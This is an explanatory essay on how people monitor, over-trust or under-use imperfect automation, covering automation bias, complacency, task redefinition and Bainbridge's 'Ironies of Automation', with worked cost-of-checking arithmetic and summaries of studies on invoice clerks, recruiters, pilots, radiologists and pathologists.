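# How people redefine tasks and lower expectations when automated systems underperform

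## Handing part of a task to an imperfect machine

Automation usually takes over part of a job, and the machine usually gets some of that part wrong. The people who do the rest of the job adjust in different ways. They may check the machine's output closely, hardly look at it, believe it over their own correct judgement, or change their idea of what the job requires so that the output is good enough. Psychologists and engineers first studied these adjustments in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. The same questions now arise in hospitals and offices, where people work with language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write, summarise and advise).

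For example, a clerk in an accounts department used to type each supplier's invoice into the payment system. Software now reads a scan of the invoice and fills in the supplier, the invoice number, the delivery date, the tax and the total. Most of the entries are correct, but the software confuses 3 with 8 on faint print, and on one supplier's layout it regularly enters the order date as the delivery date. The clerk must approve each record before the firm pays, which makes her the firm's *human oversight*, a person whose job is to monitor, approve or override a machine's output.

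She can compare every field with the paper, which takes much of the time the firm hoped to save. She can check only the large amounts and the troublesome supplier, or glance at the screen and approve. When the screen and paper disagree, she can trust the screen, assuming that the print is poor and the software is good at this. Or she can start leaving the delivery date blank, since correcting it is tedious and nobody has ever asked her about it.

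Checking less of a machine's output can be reasonable. Suppose software reads 200 invoices a day and misreads six of them, and a clerk needs half a minute to compare each one with the original. Checking them all takes 100 minutes a day, or about 17 minutes per misreading if she catches every one. This saves time if a wrong payment takes an hour of letters and phone calls to undo, but not if it takes five minutes. If most of the errors come from one supplier's layout, she does best to check that supplier's invoices and let most of the others through. *Appropriate reliance* means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. The clerk cannot know which totals are wrong before she looks, so neither one wrong payment nor a month without one proves whether she relied on the software appropriately.

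### Names for the errors

*Automation complacency* means monitoring a machine less than the situation requires, usually because it has worked well so far. A clerk is complacent if she approves an unusually large payment without reading it because the last few hundred records were fine. *Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and so setting aside contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. The clerk shows this bias if she reads 1,870 on the paper, sees 1,370 on the screen and approves 1,370.

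Researchers have typically treated complacency and automation bias separately, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that proposes one model for both. In use, the terms overlap. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article on liability for medical AI, quotes a definition of automation bias as accepting computer output in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". That would cover both the clerk who never picks up the paper and the one who reads it but defers to the computer. The distinction still matters in practice, because a rule that forces the clerk to look at the paper deals with complacency but may do nothing about bias, since the biased clerk has already looked.

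Either failing can lead to a *commission error*, which means acting on a machine's wrong output, as when the firm pays 1,370. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a supplier sends the same bill twice under slightly different numbers, software that is meant to warn of duplicates gives no warning, and the clerk approves both. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses "commission error" more narrowly, for clinicians who follow incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it. By that definition, a clerk who approves a wrong total without ever seeing the right one has not made a commission error. The broader definition includes that clerk as well as one who had seen the right total, and is more useful when the concern is how often wrong output gets through.

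In the worst case, called *negative consultation*, a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the machine's advice. To identify it, a researcher has to record the person's judgement before the advice appears. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of automation in cancer treatment, cites a study in which clinicians dropped their own correct decisions for a diagnostic system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. Comparing average accuracy before and after advice is less precise. In the radiography experiment that *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI feedback was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. The fall is a net figure, in which anyone who moved from a wrong answer to a right one cancels out someone who moved the other way, so there may have been more individual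 reversals than the average suggests.

People also make the opposite mistake, called *algorithm aversion*, when they avoid a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement, often after seeing the machine err. For example, after the software makes one embarrassing misreading, the clerk goes back to typing every invoice by hand and makes more errors than the software did.

### The assigned task and the performed task

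The clerk who leaves the delivery date blank does not fit any of these terms well, because she has changed what counts as a finished record rather than trusted a wrong date. Without that field, the software's error rate falls even though nobody has changed the software. This is *task redefinition*, in which users or organisations change the goal, boundaries or success criteria of a task so that the machine's performance suffices.

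To see that a task has changed, one needs to know what it was. Work psychology distinguishes between the task that someone assigns and the task that the worker takes on. *Toward Understanding the Role of Tasks in Behavioral Research* (Hackman, 1968) calls these the *official task* and the *private task*, terms it takes from Pepinsky and Pepinsky. The official task comes from the person who assigns it, together with rules of procedure and criteria for success. The private task is the performer's own understanding of the situation and of what they want out of it.

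Hackman defined a task as material to work on plus instructions about the operations to perform, the goal to reach or both. The performer has to perceive and interpret the task before he can work on it, and in doing so he redefines it. Hackman thought four influences were likely to matter most: how well the performer understands the task, how far he accepts it, his needs and values, and what he has learned from similar tasks. All four can have more effect when the instructions are vague. The performer then forms a hypothesis about how to proceed, acts on it and evaluates the result. If the result falls short, he tries something else. If nobody else evaluates the result, he stops when he considers it good enough.

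That last point describes the invoice clerk closely. The payment system accepts a record without a delivery date and no supervisor checks it, so her private standard becomes the firm's. Hackman's scheme fits her less well in one respect. He was writing about people in experiments who were given no machine to work with, and he placed redefinition between receiving a task and starting it, while the clerk redefined hers after weeks at the screen. But his account also includes what he called process-outcome links, the connections between what a person does and what results. People learn these only by doing the task, as the clerk did when she found that a blank date has no consequences for her.

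French-speaking work psychologists drew a similar distinction. Jacques Leplat and Jean-Michel Hoc, quoted in *Tâche*, a French sheet of definitions, defined the task in 1983 as a goal to be reached under specified conditions. The goal is the final state, and the conditions limit the states the worker may pass through, the operations available and the procedure. They distinguished this *prescribed task* from the *effective task*, a model of what the worker actually does, and from the *activity*, everything the worker draws on to carry out the task. A firm can write down the prescribed task, but an analyst has to infer the effective task from behaviour.

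A gap between the prescribed task and the actual work is normal. *Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of health and safety, gives several reasons: workers use different strategies, conditions fluctuate, chance events require responses the rules don't cover, and the people who plan a task often don't know the conditions in which others will do it. The prescribed task still remains "the central reference", even when the work transforms it. *Traits généraux de l'analyse du travail*, a French-language course text, treats the gap as a sign that the task and the worker are poorly matched. The cause may be the task (too difficult, for example), the worker (not skilled enough) or both, and the text advises analysts to look for the source of the gap before condemning it.

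People can depart from the prescribed way of doing a task without redefining it, as long as they keep the same criteria for success. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a 1972 study by Sperandio, who observed that air traffic controllers changed strategy as traffic increased. He interpreted this as trying to simplify their work and keep the load bearable while still meeting the task's requirements. It would have been task redefinition if the controllers had begun to tolerate smaller distances between aircraft because a tool could not keep them apart.

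### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Bringing in a machine also changes the assigned task, and often nobody designs the new one. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the best-known argument in the field, starts from this problem. Its author, Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, examined industrial plants under automatic control, with some examples from the flight deck.

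She argued that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves the operator with whatever he could not work out how to automate. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, and nobody may have given much thought to the support they need. In general, the operator must still watch that the automatic system is working and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not.

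Taking over from a machine requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

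The operator's knowledge of the process suffers in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge held that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching cannot replace practice. She reported a concern that the first monitors of automated plants, who had once run them by hand, were relying on skills that later generations would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in at once must act on minimal information.

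Even a motivated person cannot keep monitoring a display for much more than half an hour when little happens on it. Bainbridge called the monitoring task impossible for a deeper reason. The firm installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person can and takes more into account, so the person cannot check those decisions in real time. He can only judge in a general way whether they seem "acceptable", and if human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is unclear how it could pick out the bad ones.

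Combined with Hackman's distinction, Bainbridge's argument has a consequence that goes a step beyond her own wording. The operator is officially there to ensure that the machine's decisions are correct, but in practice he can only ensure that they do not look wrong. The way the designer divided the work has changed the criterion of success, even if no one has been careless.

Bainbridge added that by removing the easy parts of a job, automation can make the hard parts harder. The software passes the clean invoices and sends the invoice clerk the ones with handwritten corrections, foreign currencies or disputed amounts. She can deal with them because years of typing invoices taught her what each supplier normally charges. Her successor, who has only ever approved invoices on a screen, will get the same difficult ones without having learned this. The most successful systems, which rarely need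 a person, may therefore need the largest investment in training operators.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page essay that draws on other people's studies, and its most worrying cases involve processes that can go out of control within seconds or minutes. A clerk handling invoices does not depend on a delicate manual skill and can take ten minutes over something that puzzles her, so the part of the argument about knowledge applies to her better than the part about manual control. Some of the evidence Bainbridge cited also supports automation. In one pair of results, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Weaker knowledge does not always mean worse work, either. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports a study of start-ups at a thermoelectric power plant, in which operators who partly misunderstood the process performed almost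 as well as engineers. They took more variables into account and checked more often. Compensating in this way requires people who know the limits of their knowledge and have time to check, but firms often buy the machine to save time.

### When a redefinition does harm

Leaving out the delivery date could be a good decision. Suppose the warehouse now scans goods on arrival, and the head of accounts removes the date field after checking with the purchasing department that nobody still uses the date on the invoice. The task has shrunk to fit the software, and the firm has lost nothing. Now suppose the purchasing department uses those dates to claim refunds for late deliveries. The clerk leaves them out without telling anyone, the firm claims fewer and fewer refunds, and nobody connects the two for a year. The screen looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart one has to ask who chose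 the change, whether anyone noticed the lost quality, and who bears the loss.

The choice matters because the person who drops a requirement may not know what it was for. The clerk who skips a tedious field may not know that the purchasing department needs it to claim a refund. This is a reason to consult others, but not to leave every decision to managers, who may not know that the software fails on one supplier's layout. Bainbridge mentions a plant whose operators turned off the automatic control and ran the process by hand at night unless a manager was there. She took this as evidence of how much their skill meant to them. The operators may have had good reasons, but nobody can discuss or correct a change that depends on managers being absent.

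Whether anyone notices depends partly on how the machine fails. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, and she concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. By this standard, a blank date field is better than a plausible wrong date, because anyone who opens the record can see that the date is missing. A clerk who openly stops recording what the software cannot read may do less damage than one who approves whatever appears in the field. But people can grow used to the blanks, and the *accepted standard*, the lowest quality of result that users, customers or managers will let pass, can then fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

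The loss often falls on someone other than the person who saves the time. If the clerk had to file the refund claims herself, she would soon start entering the dates again. When the loss falls on another department or someone outside the firm, she doesn't have that reason to change, and even an open and deliberate choice can do harm. A firm that knows the error rate might still decide to pay whatever total the software reads and wait for suppliers to complain, which leaves the suppliers to do its checking. A large supplier with its own accounts department may accept this in return for faster payment, but a small one may not find the shortfall until it cannot pay its own bills.

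## Why people check less when a machine usually works

The first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers measured how well participants caught them. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected was either low or high throughout. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

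After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at spotting its failures than people using one with variable reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They were evidently able to monitor the routine, but stopped doing it well when they had other work.

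The study compared steady and changing reliability, and some of the steady routines performed poorly. The result therefore fits better with the idea that people relax once a machine becomes predictable, however well it performs, than with the idea that they relax because it is good. The invoice clerk may relax with mediocre software as easily as with excellent software, provided it performs the same way every day.

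### The pull of other tasks

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later argued in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The simulation shows how this might work. A participant who neglects the tracking task sees the error at once, but if she neglects the system display, usually nothing happens, because the automated routine is handling that task. Each glance at the display takes a moment away from tracking and seldom turns up anything, so she looks less often and misses some of the failures from which she would have learned to look more.

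According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. This suggests that the cause is competition for attention rather than not knowing that machines fail. Experts have other work to do too, and practising with a machine that usually works mostly means watching it work. (This reasoning does not apply to training that deliberately includes failures.) The invoice clerk may know that the software confuses 3 with 8 and still not look for the error while the phone is ringing.

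### When a check is worth its cost

None of this establishes that people check too little. For that one needs an estimate of how much checking is worthwhile. A simple rule is to check when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the machine's output is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, and L is the loss that finding it would prevent. The last term, c, is the *checking cost*, the time and effort needed to find out whether the output is right. The left side is what a check saves on average. Dividing by d × L gives a threshold: checking pays when p is greater than c / (d × L).

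Suppose a wrong payment costs the firm £1,000, a check finds 80% of errors, and each check takes about five minutes of a clerk's time, which costs £2. The firm should then want every invoice checked if the software's error rate is above 2 / (0.8 × 1,000), which is 0.25%, or one invoice in 400.

The clerk might bear only a tenth of the loss, perhaps as a reprimand and an afternoon of phone calls, but the whole cost of checking, because it takes time she needs for other work. L is then £100 for her, and the threshold rises to 2.5%. At error rates between 0.25% and 2.5%, a check benefits the firm but leaves her worse off. At a rate of 1%, for example, a batch of 1,000 invoices contains ten errors on average. Checking them all costs £2,000 and catches eight errors, which saves the firm £8,000 but the clerk only £800. She could therefore skip the checks even if she is diligent and well informed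 about the software. A manager's reminder that the software makes mistakes wouldn't solve the problem, because she would still bear the whole cost of checking and only a tenth of the loss.

The rule also suggests another way to interpret the flight simulation. For a glance at the display, c includes any tracking errors made during the glance. Without the other tasks, c falls nearly to zero, so looking is worthwhile at almost any error rate. This is consistent with what Parasuraman and colleagues found when monitoring was the only task.

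### What rare failures do to detection

A person has to know p to apply the rule, and p is harder to learn when errors are rarer. Suppose the software gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong, and a clerk who handles 200 a day checks every tenth one. If d is 0.8, she will find an error about once in every 12,500 invoices, or roughly every three months. If an update to the software tripled the error rate, checking would become worthwhile for the firm, but she could easily go for weeks without finding anything unusual.

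A clean record is also weaker evidence than it feels. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the firm's threshold of 0.25%, she would need about 1,500 consecutive checks with no errors. At five minutes each, that would take 125 hours. Hardly anyone checks that much before relaxing, so people typically judge a reliable machine from a sample too small to distinguish a very good machine from one that still needs checking.

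When errors are rare, d can fall as well. Bainbridge notes that people can watch a quiet display effectively for only about half an hour, and similarly, a clerk who no longer expects to find errors may look at a wrong total without noticing it. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold doubles to 0.5%, and a check that was worthwhile no longer is. This could be a reason to check less or to improve the checks.

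The rule doesn't account for the information each check gives about p. A firm may therefore benefit from checking a small random sample even when no single check is worthwhile on its own. Someone who stops checking altogether may have been right about the machine when she stopped, but she will not find out if p later changes.

### The dispute over complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. A person watching several things cannot look at all of them all the time, so even someone who divides her attention optimally will miss some events. They argued that people are complacent only if they check less often than is optimal.

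At an error rate of 0.1%, checking an invoice saves 80 pence on average and costs £2. A clerk who skips the check and pays one wrong bill has not chosen badly how much to check, although the payment will look careless afterwards. At 1%, she would be checking less than the firm needs but still acting sensibly given her own share of the losses. Whether she is complacent then depends on whose losses count. If complacency means monitoring less than the situation requires, the whole loss should count, including the part that falls on other people. But the word then only describes a shortfall in monitoring, which may be explained by how the firm has divided the losses.

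It is harder to say whether the people in the flight simulation were complacent in this sense. We can tell from the failures they missed that they detected less, but not how often they looked or how often they should have. Arguably, those with the variable routine had good reason to keep looking, because its error rate kept changing, and those with the constant routine had learned what they needed to know. But some constant routines were steadily poor, and a steadily poor routine is worth watching. Both readings are possible after the fact, so the experiment is good evidence that steady automation lowers detection under load, but much weaker evidence that the participants misjudged anything.

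In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel used complacency as their main example of a "folk model", a piece of everyday psychology presented as science. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that they cannot be falsified, and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. For example, accident investigators may see that a crew missed a warning, conclude that the crew was complacent, and then give complacency as the reason for missing the warning. Nothing could count against this diagnosis, because the missed warning is the only evidence for it.

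Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 by defending three related concepts: situation awareness (knowing what is happening around you), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that a large body of experiments supports these concepts, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, separately from how well people perform. Measuring them separately answers the charge of circularity. If a researcher measures trust or looking first and then uses it to predict missed failures, the prediction can turn out wrong.

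The reply is more convincing for trust than for complacency. The 1993 experiment was at least falsifiable, but it measured complacency by people's failure to notice faults, which is what complacency was supposed to explain. A study that compared how often people looked with a standard worked out in advance would satisfy Moray and Inagaki and answer most of Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint. Their complaint still seems right about accident reports and about managers who use the word "complacency" to close an inquiry.

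### Better AI and lower effort

If people check a machine less as it improves, a better machine could in principle lead to worse results. Dell'Acqua developed a formal model of this effect in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tested it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter has to accept or reject a candidate, and a machine gives her a signal between 0 and 1 about the candidate's quality. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. She can rely on the signal or investigate, which takes C away from that value but always reveals the right answer. She therefore investigates only when the chance that the signal would mislead her is greater than C, which is the checking rule with d and L both set to 1. A more precise machine gives decisive signals more often, so she investigates less often. She is always right with a useless machine, because she always investigates, and with a perfect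 machine, because she never needs to. With a machine in between, she makes some errors.

Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1. With a machine that would be right 75% of the time on its own, the recruiter investigates 80% of the candidates, and 99% of her decisions are correct. With a machine that would be right 87.5% of the time, she investigates only 41%, and her accuracy falls to 98.4%. The better machine leads to worse decisions, but the recruiter is still better off with it because the combined loss from her effort and her errors falls from 0.09 to about 0.056 per candidate. A firm would have reason to prefer the weaker machine only if wrong decisions hurt it much more than they hurt her.

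For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 job applications, deciding whether the applicant's mathematical ability was good enough for an interview. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. One group had no AI. The others had a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, and he told them how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each, and only the last 32 counted. He dropped 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

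The recruiters did respond to the quality of the tool. They followed the weaker one on about 53% of applications, the better one on about 74% and the perfect one on about 85%. The results for effort and accuracy are less tidy:

| | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | about 75.4% | about 74.4% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (scale of 1 to 10) | 7.08 | about 7.37 | about 7.16 |
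| Seconds per application | 20.2 | about 30 | about 19 |

Recruiters using the two tools made correct decisions at statistically indistinguishable rates (p = 0.5). The difference behind the headline result appears only in the second measure, which also accounts for recruiters' confidence, and it is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The evidence on time is stronger. Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about ten seconds more on each application than recruiters with no AI, while those with the better tool spent about as long as those with no AI. This does not show that good AI made recruiters less attentive. The number of clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ clearly between users of the two tools.

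The weaker tool mostly helped recruiters who said they had considerable hiring experience. Less experienced recruiters made the correct decision slightly more often with the better tool, although the estimates for both groups are imprecise. So even if the result holds, it would not justify giving everyone a worse tool.

The study has been influential. HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a post-doctoral fellow, counts it among its foundational research. Retellings have also exaggerated the finding. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the paper's estimates, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better.

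Collins also objects that the instructions for the two tools differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Any of these words might have produced the effect. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more hopeful about the difference in time. His other objection is more damaging. The better tool was right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters who used it were right only about 74% of the time. For every 100 applications, they spoiled about ten more correct recommendations than they fixed wrong ones, so their problem, if they had one, was that they changed too many.

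### Why people underuse reliable aids

People working with a decision aid often do worse than the aid alone could be expected to do, an observation that Rieger and Manzey (2020) used as the starting point for their luggage-screening experiments. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

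People seem to fall further short of the best use of an aid as the aid gets better. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people had to detect a signal with and without a diagnostic aid. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid from person to person, and compared each result with what an ideal strategy would have achieved. People fell short of the ideal throughout, but they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They had the most to gain from relying on the aid in those conditions, but did not increase their reliance enough.

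Part of the gap is arithmetic. If an aid is right 75% of the time, overriding it at random on one case in ten lowers accuracy to 70%. If the aid is right 95% of the time, the same habit lowers accuracy to 86%. The drop is nine points instead of five because more of the overrides replace right answers with wrong ones.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, suggests three reasons why people interfere with a decision aid's recommendations. They want to contribute something, especially when they are legally or ethically responsible for the decision. They act as if the aid were less accurate than it is, even when they have seen the statistics. And they give less weight to advice from a machine than to the same advice from a person. The article also mentions that people usually have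 no way of knowing which recommendations are wrong. Even someone with none of the three tendencies could therefore do worse than the aid.

These findings are compatible with complacency. In the flight simulation, a malfunction that the automation missed was dealt with only if the participant noticed it, so less attention meant fewer failures found. In luggage screening and recruitment, the person decides every case and can override good advice as well as bad. She may look less carefully than she used to and still override the aid more often than she should. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) allow for both problems, noting that human overseers can fail to detect wrong outputs and can also introduce errors of their own.

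The checking rule needs a correction to cover this. It assumes that a check may miss an error but never creates one. That is nearly true for the invoice clerk, who has the paper in front of her. A recruiter has nothing similar to compare with, so her check is really a second opinion. If f is the chance that a check overturns a correct output, and overturning it costs as much as letting an error through, then checking pays only when

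p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × L

With the earlier figures and f at 1%, the firm's threshold rises from 0.25% to about 1.5%. A person who checks every output of an aid that is wrong 1% of the time does more harm than good if she wrongly overturns 1% of its correct outputs, even if she catches four out of five of its errors.

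## How wrong advice replaces a correct judgement

The recruiters and luggage screeners lost accuracy by overruling good advice. People also make the opposite mistake and give up a correct judgement because a machine recommends something else. This is hard to detect because someone who gives the same wrong answer as a machine may have deferred to it or made the mistake independently.

### Counting changed answers

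Suppose the invoice software also recommends which bills to hold as possible frauds. To find out how this advice affects the clerk, a researcher asks her to record her own answer (hold or pay), shows her the recommendation, and then records her final answer. Over 1,000 bills, the results might look like this:

| | Software right (900 bills) | Software wrong (100 bills) |
|---|---|---|
| Her first answer was right | 730 | 70, of which she changes 21 |
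| Her first answer was wrong | 170, of which she changes 85 | 30 |

The clerk's final answers match 51 of the 100 wrong recommendations. In 30 of those cases she had already made the same mistake, so only 21 are negative consultations. A researcher who saw only her final answers might call all 51 automation bias.

The 21 reversals are 30% of the 70 cases in which she was right and the advice was wrong, but only 2.1% of all the bills. The first figure measures how strongly wrong advice sways her, while the second measures how much it harms her work overall, which also depends on how often the software is wrong. Either could be called the rate of automation bias, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its denominator. She also corrected 85 of her own errors, so her total of right answers rose from 800 to 864, though the software alone would have got 900.

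People sometimes change their minds without any advice. If the clerk looked at the 70 bills again with no recommendation and reversed herself on seven, the advice would account for only 14 of the 21 reversals. The design therefore needs a control group that answers twice unaided. Writing down an answer first may also make the clerk more inclined to stick to her own judgement than if she had seen the recommendation straight away. A researcher can avoid both problems by randomly choosing who gets advice, but will then see only the net difference between the groups.

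### Students and pilots in flight simulators

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever they passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and map were always right, and afterwards all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. Over 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

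On average, students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Since both groups had the same gauges and map, the monitor must have caused most of these omission errors. Students with the monitor also obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one obeyed none. Students without it received no instructions, so there is no matching figure for them, but they had no reason to press a button when the gauges were normal.

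The monitor still helped overall. Skitka reports that students averaged 88.7 correct responses over all 100 events with the monitor and 83.7 without it. The aided students averaged more because they did much better on the 88 events that the monitor handled correctly. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, unaided participants outperformed aided ones, which is true of the events on which the monitor failed. If both groups had kept the same success rates on each kind of event, the monitor's overall advantage would have disappeared once it failed on about one event in five.

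Professional pilots also acted on a false warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a display warned of an engine fire that did not exist. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that shutting down an engine without other signs was less safe. The study had no unaided group for comparison, but the pilots acted against their own stated standard. In a separate study the article mentions, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the fault automatically.

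### Radiologists, pathologists and other doctors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. These percentages come from different images, so we can't tell from them how many of the wrong grades the radiologists would have given unaided. But the 60-point gap among the least experienced is too large to explain by radiologists making the same errors on their own, unless the images with wrong suggestions were much harder than the rest.

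Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, although all of them had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. This trial also had no unaided group, so part of the gap may exist because the doctors given faulty advice had fewer correct recommendations to help them, rather than because the errors misled them.

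*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did record people's answers before they saw the AI's advice. In the study, 28 pathology specialists estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again while seeing an AI's prediction. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

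The researchers counted an estimate of the tumour cell percentage as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a genetic test that often follows needs at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 aided readings, the specialists switched sides to agree with the AI. They went from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. Those 38 are the 7% "automation bias rate" in the paper's abstract, which is a share of all aided readings. The share must be higher among readings in which the specialist had been right and the AI was wrong.

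By this measure, switching to the AI's side did slightly more harm than good. But with the AI, the average distance between the estimate and the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can be true because moving an estimate from 70% to 55% when the true value is 50% makes it more accurate without changing the decision on whether the sample is good enough for the test, while a small move from 27% to 23% can reverse that decision. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on whether the task is to estimate the percentage or to judge the sample.

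Nobody in the experiment read the images twice without the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a great deal between specialists, and some of the 38 reversals may be cases in which someone whose first estimate was near the 25% line would have crossed it on a second reading even without the AI. The same may be true of some of the 29 improvements.

### Time pressure and anchoring

There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the countdown made reversals more severe, since the wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. But with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that the specialists generally moved further towards the AI's estimates when they were short of time.

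A standard way to measure this movement is the *weight of advice*:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Someone who starts at 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Using a variant of this measure that always stays between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

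They interpret the movement towards the AI as *anchoring*, the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information just because one has seen it. But moving halfway towards advice is often sensible. If a person's errors and the machine's errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that gives the most accurate result is

w = s² / (s² + a²)

where s² is the variance of the person's errors and a² is the variance of the machine's. When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, which is about what the specialists used. The formula can also justify giving the AI more weight under the countdown, because the specialists' own estimates were less accurate then.

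Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration of anchoring used irrelevant numbers, which people should have ignored, but the AI's predictions contained real information. A supplementary analysis by Rosbach and colleagues found that specialists still moved towards the prediction when it was worse than their own estimate, though less far. This shows the downside of using the advice, but the specialists could not be sure which predictions were bad.

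### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

People in experiments followed correct AI advice in 92.7% of cases and wrong advice in almost 80%, according to Newstream's *Slepá víra v AI může být nový ekonomický problém*, a Czech business article. The figures come from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments run at the Wharton School. The paper describes "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and reasoning.

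Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people answered unaided and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

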